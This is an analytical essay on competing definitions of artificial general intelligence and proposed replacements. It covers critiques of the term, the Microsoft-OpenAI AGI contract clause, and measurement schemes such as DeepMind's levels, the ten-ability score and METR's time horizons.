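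Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Science* in 2024 that AI researchers tend to think of intelligence as an individual agent's ability to reach goals or earn rewards, which engineers can keep increasing. She added that many people who study intelligence in humans and animals think of it as a mixture of general and specialized abilities that depends on a body and a particular way of life. If she is right, agreeing on a definition of the term would not end the dispute, because the two groups also disagree about what intelligence is. Mitchell expected long-term scientific research to settle the matter, rather than lawsuits or debates in the media.

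### The fuzzy boundary

"AGI" is both fuzzy and ambiguous. A fuzzy word means roughly the same thing to everyone who uses it but has no exact boundary. "Bald" is fuzzy because no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. An ambiguous word has more than one distinct meaning, such as "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river.

Goertzel's comparison with life is a good reply to the complaint that the term is fuzzy. Biologists can't agree whether viruses are alive, but they have no doubts about dogs or stones, and they can study dogs without settling the question about viruses. The comparison works less well against the complaint about rival definitions, because AGI researchers disagree even about cases that ought to be clear. Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models were general, while Goertzel thinks that Astra, which is far more capable,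 still falls short.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, until they found that burning things combine with oxygen instead. The main problem with phlogiston was that it didn't exist, not that the idea was vague, since chemists had a fairly good idea of what it was supposed to do.

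Whether the comparison is fair depends on what "general intelligence" refers to. Biologists once explained living things by a vital force, and they still had living things to study after they gave up that idea. Similarly, researchers might find that no single ingredient makes a system general, but some systems would still handle a wider range of tasks than others. Vallor's comparison therefore threatens the strong reading of the core AGI hypothesis when its defenders rely on a special factor that only general systems have, but not the plainer use of "general" to describe scope.

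Irving gave another reply in 2026, comparing the pursuit of AGI to a drive toward a region whose edges matter only when the driver gets close. Someone driving from Amsterdam to the Alps doesn't need to know which foothill counts as the first mountain, because the early part of the route is the same either way. This is a sensible answer for most of AGI's history. In 1997, nobody needed an exact definition to see that Deep Blue was far from AGI.

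The reply has two limits. First, it assumes that everyone has roughly the same goal. People with different goals can share some early work, but they will have to choose different approaches long before they reach those goals. A company that wants systems to do paid work has reason to train them on one job after another, whereas someone who accepts Goertzel's definition might spend the same money on a new architecture. Second, by Irving's own reasoning, the exact boundary of AGI starts to matter once people think they are close to it, as many did by September 2026.

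### Value judgments in the definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2024 that no definition of AGI can be neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes behavior and evaluates it. "Healthy" works the same way, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body and implies that its condition is good. Similarly, a definition of AGI has to specify which abilities are worth having, and it describes a technology that someone thinks is worth building. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examine the choices behind the best-known definitions, including individualism, the assumption that intelligence belongs to single agents.

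One choice is whether to count only economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar similarly proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Standards like these imply that other work matters less. On a strict reading, they would count the care a man receives at home from a paid nurse but not the same care from his daughter. The "Levels of AGI" framework rejects a purely economic standard for this reason, even though economic value is easier to measure than many other things people care about.

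Definitions also differ on whether an AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The coffee test requires a body. The "Levels of AGI" framework leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that it gives no reason for this, since physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. They regard ranking the mental above the physical as a value judgment that could affect which machines people build.

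The last of these choices is between processes and outcomes. The "Levels of AGI" framework counts only what a system can accomplish, which excludes any requirement that it be conscious or learn as a child does. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued against copying human thought processes because methods that do so tend to lose to general methods that make use of more computing power. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield replies that AI researchers can still build more useful systems by learning from the brain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Summerfield doesn't say whom the systems should be useful to.

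That objection is weaker than the ones about economic value and embodiment, because whether copying the brain produces more capable machines is largely a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on who benefits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention a possible argument for keeping the question out of definitions, which is that defining a word is a bad way to settle a question of fact.

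They are more persuasive about scales that claim to be neutral. The "Levels of AGI" paper set out to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but a single scale may not suit all three purposes. Someone worried about risk would give a lot of weight to a system's ability to design a dangerous virus and little to its ability to translate poetry, while someone measuring progress might weight them equally.

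None of this makes the concept of AGI unusable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgments and want people to make them openly. A government that sets a poverty line has to judge what people need, but the number of people below that line is then a matter of fact. A definition of AGI can work the same way if its supporters admit what they chose and why. Goertzel's and Irving's replies don't help here because both are about where the boundary of AGI lies, and knowing roughly where it lies doesn't give anyone a good reason to pursue AGI.

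### The case against AGI as a goal

In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and both of his earlier co-authors joined 13 other researchers to write *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They identify six "traps", which are obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- The "illusion of consensus" is the false impression that people who share a word also share a goal. Their examples are news stories and corporate material that repeat claims about AGI as though everyone knew what it was.
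- "Supercharging bad science" refers to vague concepts that lead to claims nobody can test. In one example, researchers presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual setting as evidence of "imagination", a word that normally describes a human faculty.
- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating political or ethical choices as purely technical. The group includes Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence here, because it says nothing about the social goals it might serve.
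- A "goal lottery" occurs when luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks merit. The group gives the examples of OpenAI's economic definition and the race for top benchmark scores, which earn researchers money and reputation but are a poor guide to how models perform in real use.
- "Generality debt" builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The group lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as doing many tasks, accepting many kinds of data, and coping with data that was not in the training set. Most papers that depend on the idea never define it.
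- "Normalized exclusion" means that the people and disciplines AI affects have little say in its goals. One example is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI by profits, a standard unlikely to reflect what most communities need.

The group recommends that researchers describe their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many routes with computing power spread more evenly among them, and let more disciplines and communities help choose the goals. For example, a team that now describes its work as a step toward AGI might instead say that it wants to help rural clinics find a particular cancer earlier, and ask the clinics whether that would be useful.

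The paper also considers the reply that better definitions would solve these problems. It grants that the "Levels of AGI" framework avoids some of them, for example by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. But it argues that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also argues that "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong cultural associations that even a careful definition would not prevent hype. This last point is a good one, since researchers can define a word precisely but can't control what investors take it to mean.

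The case that AGI in particular is to blame is weaker. The group acknowledges that most of these problems exist throughout AI research, and supports the claim that AGI makes them worse mainly with examples. One of the examples could support the other side. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. That is a good argument for pursuing many approaches at once, but expert systems were narrow, so the field didn't make this mistake by pursuing AGI.

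If researchers insist on one overarching goal, the group suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is admirable but at least as vague as AGI, and it leaves even more room for disagreement about values.

A researcher could also accept all three recommendations and keep using the term. "AGI" can describe a kind of system without being anyone's main goal, just as engineers can talk about supersonic flight without wanting every aircraft company to attempt it. The paper is therefore a better argument against organizing a field around AGI than against having the concept. It also answers Irving better than the complaint about fuzziness does, because it questions whether everyone should pursue the same goal.

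### Who benefits from the vagueness

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender make a more political accusation. They call AGI a vague name for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say the term is also "a means to avoid accountability" while technology executives collect billions in private investment and public money. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for example, said people shouldn't worry about AI's effect on the climate because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender add that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had just passed.

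The critics are right that a vague term can make a promise hard to check. If a company promised to halve deaths from a particular cancer by 2030, anyone could check that year whether it had done so. A company that promises AGI can announce success under an easy definition or ask for more time under a hard one.

But that doesn't make the concept empty. Food companies could once largely decide what "organic" meant, and governments responded by writing standards for the word. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That description is much harder to defend now that language models have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, although the point about accountability doesn't depend on it.

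The vagueness of "AGI" can help skeptics as well as proponents avoid being wrong. Musser recalls that after each advance, such as the programs that beat people at chess and Go, the AI field used to redefine the boundary between machines and humans to keep the two separate. Now, Musser writes, the leading laboratories are trying to erase that boundary.

Goertzel's comparison does little to answer this complaint, because someone stood to make billions of dollars from a ruling on AGI, while hardly anyone stands to make that much from a ruling that viruses are alive.

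### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided it with computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI insisted that exclusive rights to the technology would return to it once it achieved AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in OpenAI's charter is almost identical but refers to "systems", so a large collection of specialized services might have met the charter's definition but not the contract's.

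For years OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it prematurely. A 2023 agreement set a more measurable test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The technology publication The Information reported these terms in December 2024, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes its report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

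The profit test replaced a vague standard with a number, but one that had little to do with generality. A narrow program that was extremely good at placing advertisements might pass, while a broadly capable one that cost too much to run might fail. The test was also less exact than it seemed, because someone would have to judge whether a system was able to generate the profits before it had done so.

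The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel's decision would affect several things:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters put the share at about 20 percent, so the verdict was worth roughly $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue.
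- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, as would its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies build on the models.

The revision made AGI matter less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. It also took the final decision away from a company with a strong interest in the answer. But the announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition they would use, and a panel can make the decision more impartial without making the question clearer. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement that said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

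Meanwhile, the chief executives of both companies played down the idea of AGI. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Late that year he also said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and the world had barely noticed, Reuters reports. Nobody treated this as a declaration under the contract. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10 percent growth in the world economy.

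Reuters thought the vague wording and the sums involved made a contractual dispute almost inevitable, and compared the clause with contracts in other industries. Catastrophe bonds, for example, pay out after rare disasters such as hurricanes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their bond covered. Such bonds have since moved toward triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs often tie part of the price to whether regulators approve the drug by a certain date.

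On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a simpler solution based on fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that it will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported this as fact.

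The comparison with life stops working when a contract depends on the definition, as the history of the clause shows. Biologists can leave borderline cases of life unsettled, but a hospital needs a definite rule for when a patient has died, because inheritance and organ donation depend on it. Researchers studying generality can mostly work without such a rule, but companies that tie payments to AGI need one, as would a government that tied legal duties to it.

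In September 2026, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the panel's answer.

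## 2016 to 2026: proposed replacements for the two categories

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with calendar dates because they only needed a rule in their contract for when payments would end. People who compare AI systems, plan research or write laws still need words for what a system can do, and for many purposes two categories are too few. Some of the alternatives they have proposed since 2016 turn the two categories into a grid or a score, add a category, or replace AGI with a new goal. Others classify AI by its effects on society, the law that applies to its makers, or the length of the tasks it can finish.

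### A grid of performance and generality

The best-known alternative is the framework in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It divides AI into narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It then assigns each system to one of six levels based on performance. The table uses the names and examples from the paper's September 2025 revision.

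| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
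| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a program's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard higher than it sounds. If one adult in ten could read music, a program that read it better than half of those adults would be better than 95 percent of all adults.

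Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. They classified ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because, as of September 2023, these systems were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

The level assigned to a very uneven system could depend almost entirely on how many tasks count as "most". For example, a system might outperform everyone on eight of ten tests and do no better than an unskilled person on the other two. It would be at Level 5, which Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence, if eight were enough, but at Level 1, alongside the ChatGPT of 2023, if nine were required. Morris and colleagues mention 90 percent as a possible threshold but don't set one, though they expect it to be very high and probably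 below 100 percent.

They don't supply a set of tests either, but propose a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. Anyone could show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Once the remaining failures were rare and odd enough, testers could treat the system as having reached the level. This is sensible, but someone has to run the benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or tests, and that those decisions remain tied to DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being tested. The changes so far look harmless. For example, the 2025 revision renamed Level 4, which used to be "Virtuoso".

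The grid's main strength is that it can accommodate rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition with Emerging AGI, OpenAI's with Exceptional AGI, and many others with Competent AGI, which is also what Genewein and colleagues mean by "AGI". Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about a system's level and differ only about which level counts as AGI.

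Its main weakness is that it has only two levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed their five-level scale for this reason. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change by adding a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks in several domains. Both changes would help describe language models, but neither settles which tasks to count.

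### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical research on mental tests. The theory divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper derives ten abilities from it, gives each a weight of 10 percent, and counts a system that scores 100 percent as an AGI.

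Testers award the points for specific tasks. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. On common sense, one of these parts, a system earns either both points or none. To earn them, it must score above 85 percent on a test of everyday physics and above 80 percent on a test of moral common sense, without using a search engine.

The table shows the scores for two OpenAI models.

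| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems without a learned method | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
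| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Handling speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point rise came from seeing and hearing, and most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which the tests measure by asking a model, for example, to summarize the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

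In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only these two models. In his early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expected newer models to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that they would reach 100 percent. He also guessed that 100 percent would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

Because the ten abilities have equal weights, strengths in some can make up for a complete lack of another. A system with eight points out of ten on every ability would score 80 percent. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90 percent, although in an office job it couldn't remember its colleagues from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along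 with the total.

They also compare intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest components, and which may not run at all if one part is broken. The total score does not reflect this limit, because a system that entirely lacks one ability loses at most ten points.

A geometric mean, for example, would fit the engine analogy better. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

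| Invented profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks except zero for long-term memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| Eight out of ten on everything | 80% | 80% |
| Full marks except zero for auditory processing | 90% | 0% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to the ordinary average. It combines many kinds of average, from lenient ones to ones that depend mostly on the weakest abilities. GPT-5 scores about 24 percent on this measure, compared with an ordinary average of 58 percent in the version of the scores the paper used.

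The last row of the table shows why this isn't a complete solution. A deaf person could have that profile, and nobody should conclude that such a person has no general intelligence. Deaf people can read, write and sign, but nothing substitutes as well for memory of the previous day. No formula that treats the ten abilities alike can make this distinction. To choose the right formula, researchers would have to know how much each ability depends on the others, which is the subject of Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy.

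Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that make up for abilities a model lacks. Developers often give a model a very long text to work from because it can't store new memories, or a search tool because it recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. But people also use notebooks and libraries, so a workaround isn't a defect just because it is external. A better argument against relying on long texts is that they are slow and expensive to process and become impractical when a job takes weeks. This is a claim about performance, which testers could check by giving systems jobs of that length.

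### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, avoids the problem of averaging by not computing a total. Morris and Legg, who worked on the "Levels of AGI" paper, are among its authors. The paper lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

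Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them, and have an independent party check the results. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Testers would then report the percentage of these adults that the system outperformed on each faculty, for example 95 percent on reasoning and 20 percent on learning.

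The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education, whether or not they have any particular skill, whereas "Levels of AGI" uses adults who have the relevant skill. Most adults can't program, for example, so a beginner's program might beat the median adult in the sample but would fall far below the median skilled programmer.

According to the paper, a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample, but far fewer than half of people would pass the same test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, as the g factor shows, so the real share would be higher. A machine that passed would still be more evenly capable than a typical person, who is below the median on at least one faculty.

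DeepMind has published profiles only for imaginary systems. According to the paper, existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The gap in learning matters most for the distinction between narrow and general AI, since a narrow system is one that people have to rework when its task changes.

The paper also recommends testing each system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. It acknowledges the awkward consequence that the intelligence attributed to a model will depend on its harness, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent. Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with its two harnesses show how large this effect can be.

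### Artificial adaptive intelligence

Other proposals keep categories but change the list. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk argues that researchers have almost no language for what lies between narrow AI and AGI, and proposes an intermediate stage. An adaptive system performs competitively on diverse tasks without any hyperparameters for people to tune. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose because the system doesn't learn them, such as the number of layers in a neural network or how quickly it changes during training.

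Kriuk arranges AI in four stages:

1. Narrow systems have many hyperparameters that people must set.
2. Automated systems use other programs to set them, but those programs have hyperparameters of their own.
3. Adaptive systems leave none for people to set.
4. General systems also form their own goals.

Kriuk says that no system without hyperparameters exists yet, and classes large language models as "broader narrow intelligence". They cover an enormous range of tasks, but people still have to choose the wording of instructions, which documents to supply, and how to fine-tune the model. The models also can't change their own structure, so one with 70 billion parameters stays the same even if a decision tree, a series of branching questions, would suit the problem better. This conclusion resembles Goertzel's idea of closed-scope AI, but Goertzel thought training material limited the models'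 range, while Kriuk blames their dependence on human choices.

The point about structure is weaker for models that can write and run programs. If a decision tree is the best tool, such a model can build one, much as Astra wrote its own software libraries during ARC-AGI-3 games. The model's internal structure stays fixed, but so does most of a person's brain structure while they make a tool.

Counting hyperparameters also has a loophole. An engineer can fix a setting permanently, which leaves nothing to tune but doesn't remove the human choice. Kriuk's requirement of competitive performance on diverse tasks excludes the crudest cases, since a badly chosen fixed setting would fail on many tasks. But the definition then depends heavily on that requirement, which raises the familiar question of which tasks to use.

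Kriuk adds that building and operating a leading model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people than a narrow model did in 2016. But the number of tasks also matters. If 5 people maintained a program for one task and 1,000 people maintained a model for 10,000 tasks, the model would need one-fiftieth as many people per task.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would drop generality as a goal altogether. LeCun is one of the four co-authors, and the paper develops his view that human intelligence is specialized. It sets three conditions for a useful goal: the goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent, and people must be able to measure progress. The group finds that the usual definitions of AGI all fail:

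- Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent, because it calls human abilities general.
- Legg and Hutter's is not achievable, because no system with finite resources could do well in such a vast range of environments.
- OpenAI's is not measurable, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, so a system that spoke no languages but could learn any in a day would score higher than one that spoke 50 but could never learn another. Their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call the result general and don't want to measure it against people.

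This focus on learning is useful, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that researchers can measure something like it. ARC Prize counts the actions a player needs for each level because a score based only on finishing would not show how efficiently the player learned the game. Once the leading models worked out the rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

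But a system's learning speed can vary by task. One system might learn board games in an hour and languages in a month, and another might do the reverse. Ranking them requires weighting the tasks, as with every other measure of scope. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined. They suggest that it could mean economic value or whatever society agrees on, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice determines which non-human tasks count, so the objection that definitions of AGI contain hidden value judgments applies to this proposal too.

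It isn't clear that their goal is more achievable than the ones they reject, because the ability to exceed people at any human task is extremely broad. They answer that the system only has to be able to learn each task, not master all of them at once, which does make a difference when resources are limited. But they also use the no-free-lunch theorem against general systems, and that theorem applies to methods of learning. If real tasks have enough in common for one method to learn any of them, the theorem is not much of an obstacle to AGI either.

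They argue for specialization, saying that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. Tasks can compete for a model's limited capacity, and AlphaFold made dramatic progress by concentrating on one scientific problem. But when the general-purpose model Astra could keep its reasoning, it outscored the contest's specially built winner on ARC-AGI-3. This shows that specialization isn't always the deciding factor in practice. It doesn't refute the argument, which concerns systems with equal resources, because Astra almost certainly had far more. Companies can spend much more on one model if millions of people will use it for different things.

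*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses another new label, for systems that are good on average but unreliable in ways users find hard to predict. Suppose two systems each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. One fails only on tax questions, so its users can ask an accountant about those. The other fails on scattered questions that look just like the ones it gets right, so its users have to check every answer. Neither a level nor an average would show this difference. The label describes reliability, though, and could apply to a narrow or a general system.

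### Effects, law and time

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI". Todd summarizes it as AI that could cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd likes the term because it picks out what matters most about AI and allows for systems that aren't very general. A program brilliant at scientific research but useless at most other jobs could still be transformative. Todd also mentions a drawback, which is that the term doesn't explain which abilities would have such effects.

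An AI system's effects also depend on how people use it. If two countries had the same AI but one banned it from hospitals, schools and factories, only the other would change much. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Karnofsky's definition also refers to what AI could cause, but people might not know whether a system qualified until decades after its release.

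Some writers prefer to name particular abilities that would have large effects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the term "AGI" not very useful and recommends basing policy on three abilities instead, namely highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a system could threaten national security without counting as an AGI, for example because it could not fold clothes. Todd similarly suggests asking whether AI can automate coding, AI research or most remote work. These questions are clearer than whether AGI has arrived, but the answers reveal little about how broad a system's abilities are. Hendrycks helped to define AGI seven months later, but the earlier complaint was about an unspecified threshold, and the ten-ability score specifies one.

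The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made generality a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An introductory passage adds that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and has learned from a large amount of data through large-scale self-supervision. Self-supervision means learning from the data itself instead of from human labels, as a language model does when it predicts the next word.

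The Act does not require human-level ability, so a model can legally be general-purpose even if no one would call it an AGI. Its provider then has duties such as documenting how it trained and tested the model. "Significant generality" is no more exact than "general". The number of parameters is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to generality, since a billion-parameter model trained only on weather records might still do only one job.

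METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that finishes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and almost no week-long tasks has a horizon of two hours, even if the model itself takes only a few minutes. The AGI Society lists this approach among the newer ways to evaluate general intelligence.

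In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

Long tasks usually involve planning and recovering from mistakes, so the time horizon is better evidence of the ability to work independently than a short exam is. But METR's tasks are largely in software, so the time horizon is weak evidence of scope. A program that could do 27 hours of coding and nothing else might get the same time horizon as one that could also run a shop.

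### A chess engine, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra

The table places three systems in each scheme. Stockfish is a modern chess program. An asterisk means that nobody has published a classification of that system or its type, so the entry is an illustration based on the scheme's definition. The table omits DeepMind's 2026 profiles because they cover no real systems.

| Scheme | Stockfish | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra |
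|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman narrow AI | Emerging AGI | Emerging or Competent AGI* |
| Ten-ability score | About 0%* | 27% | Above 57%* |
| Kriuk's stages | Narrow | Narrow but broader | Narrow but broader* |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No* | No* | No, but learns new games quickly* |
| Transformative AI | No* | No* | Too early to tell* |
| General-purpose AI model in EU law | No* | Yes* | Yes* |
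| METR's time horizon | None* | Under an hour* | Up to about 27 hours* |

Astra is hard to place on DeepMind's grid because most of its published results are percentages of tasks completed. OpenAI reports 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, but that score doesn't show what percentage of skilled adults would have done better. Forrester calls Astra "competent AGI" on its own four-stage scale, but that stage is much less demanding than DeepMind's Level 2.

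The schemes differ most on GPT-4. DeepMind's grid and the AI Act put it on the general side, while Kriuk's stages put it on the narrow side with Stockfish. In the table, the AI Act puts GPT-4 and Astra in the same category, although their time horizons suggest an enormous difference.

Some of these disagreements are harmless because the schemes have different purposes. A regulator deciding who must document a model doesn't need to know how much better it is than last year's. The disagreement between Kriuk and DeepMind is more substantial. Kriuk explicitly rejects the view that the gap between narrow AI and AGI is only quantitative, and argues that larger models extend narrow intelligence without changing its kind. DeepMind's grid counts a model as general if it can do enough different tasks, however it was built. Their disagreement is close to the dispute over the core AGI hypothesis, which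 new labels can't settle.

### Which objections remain

The objection about single, bounded agents applies to some of these schemes more than others. The ten-ability score and the levels can apply to a team of agents, as long as testers treat the team as one system. A loose economy of agents would be much harder to test. Transformative AI doesn't have to be a single bounded system, because a large collection of Drexler's specialized services could transform society just as a single machine could. The AI Act's category applies to individual models, so a collection of narrow models might fall outside it even if together they could do as much as a general one.

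Most of the schemes avoid the objection that no intelligence is general by covering only tasks people can do, so they provide little information about other abilities. The ten-ability score stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so Stockfish gets no extra credit for playing chess better than any person. DeepMind's top level allows for skills that people lack, and superhuman adaptable intelligence includes them by definition, but neither scheme specifies which ones to test.

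The proposed replacements still depend on value judgments. The ten-ability score gives speed the same weight as reasoning, though Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would also be reasonable. Both their score and DeepMind's levels leave out physical skills. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complained that DeepMind never explained the omission. Morris and colleagues do mention that robots lag behind other AI, but that would explain low scores on physical tasks without justifying their exclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason for the omission because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors, although their speed tests include how fast a system can move a mouse pointer.

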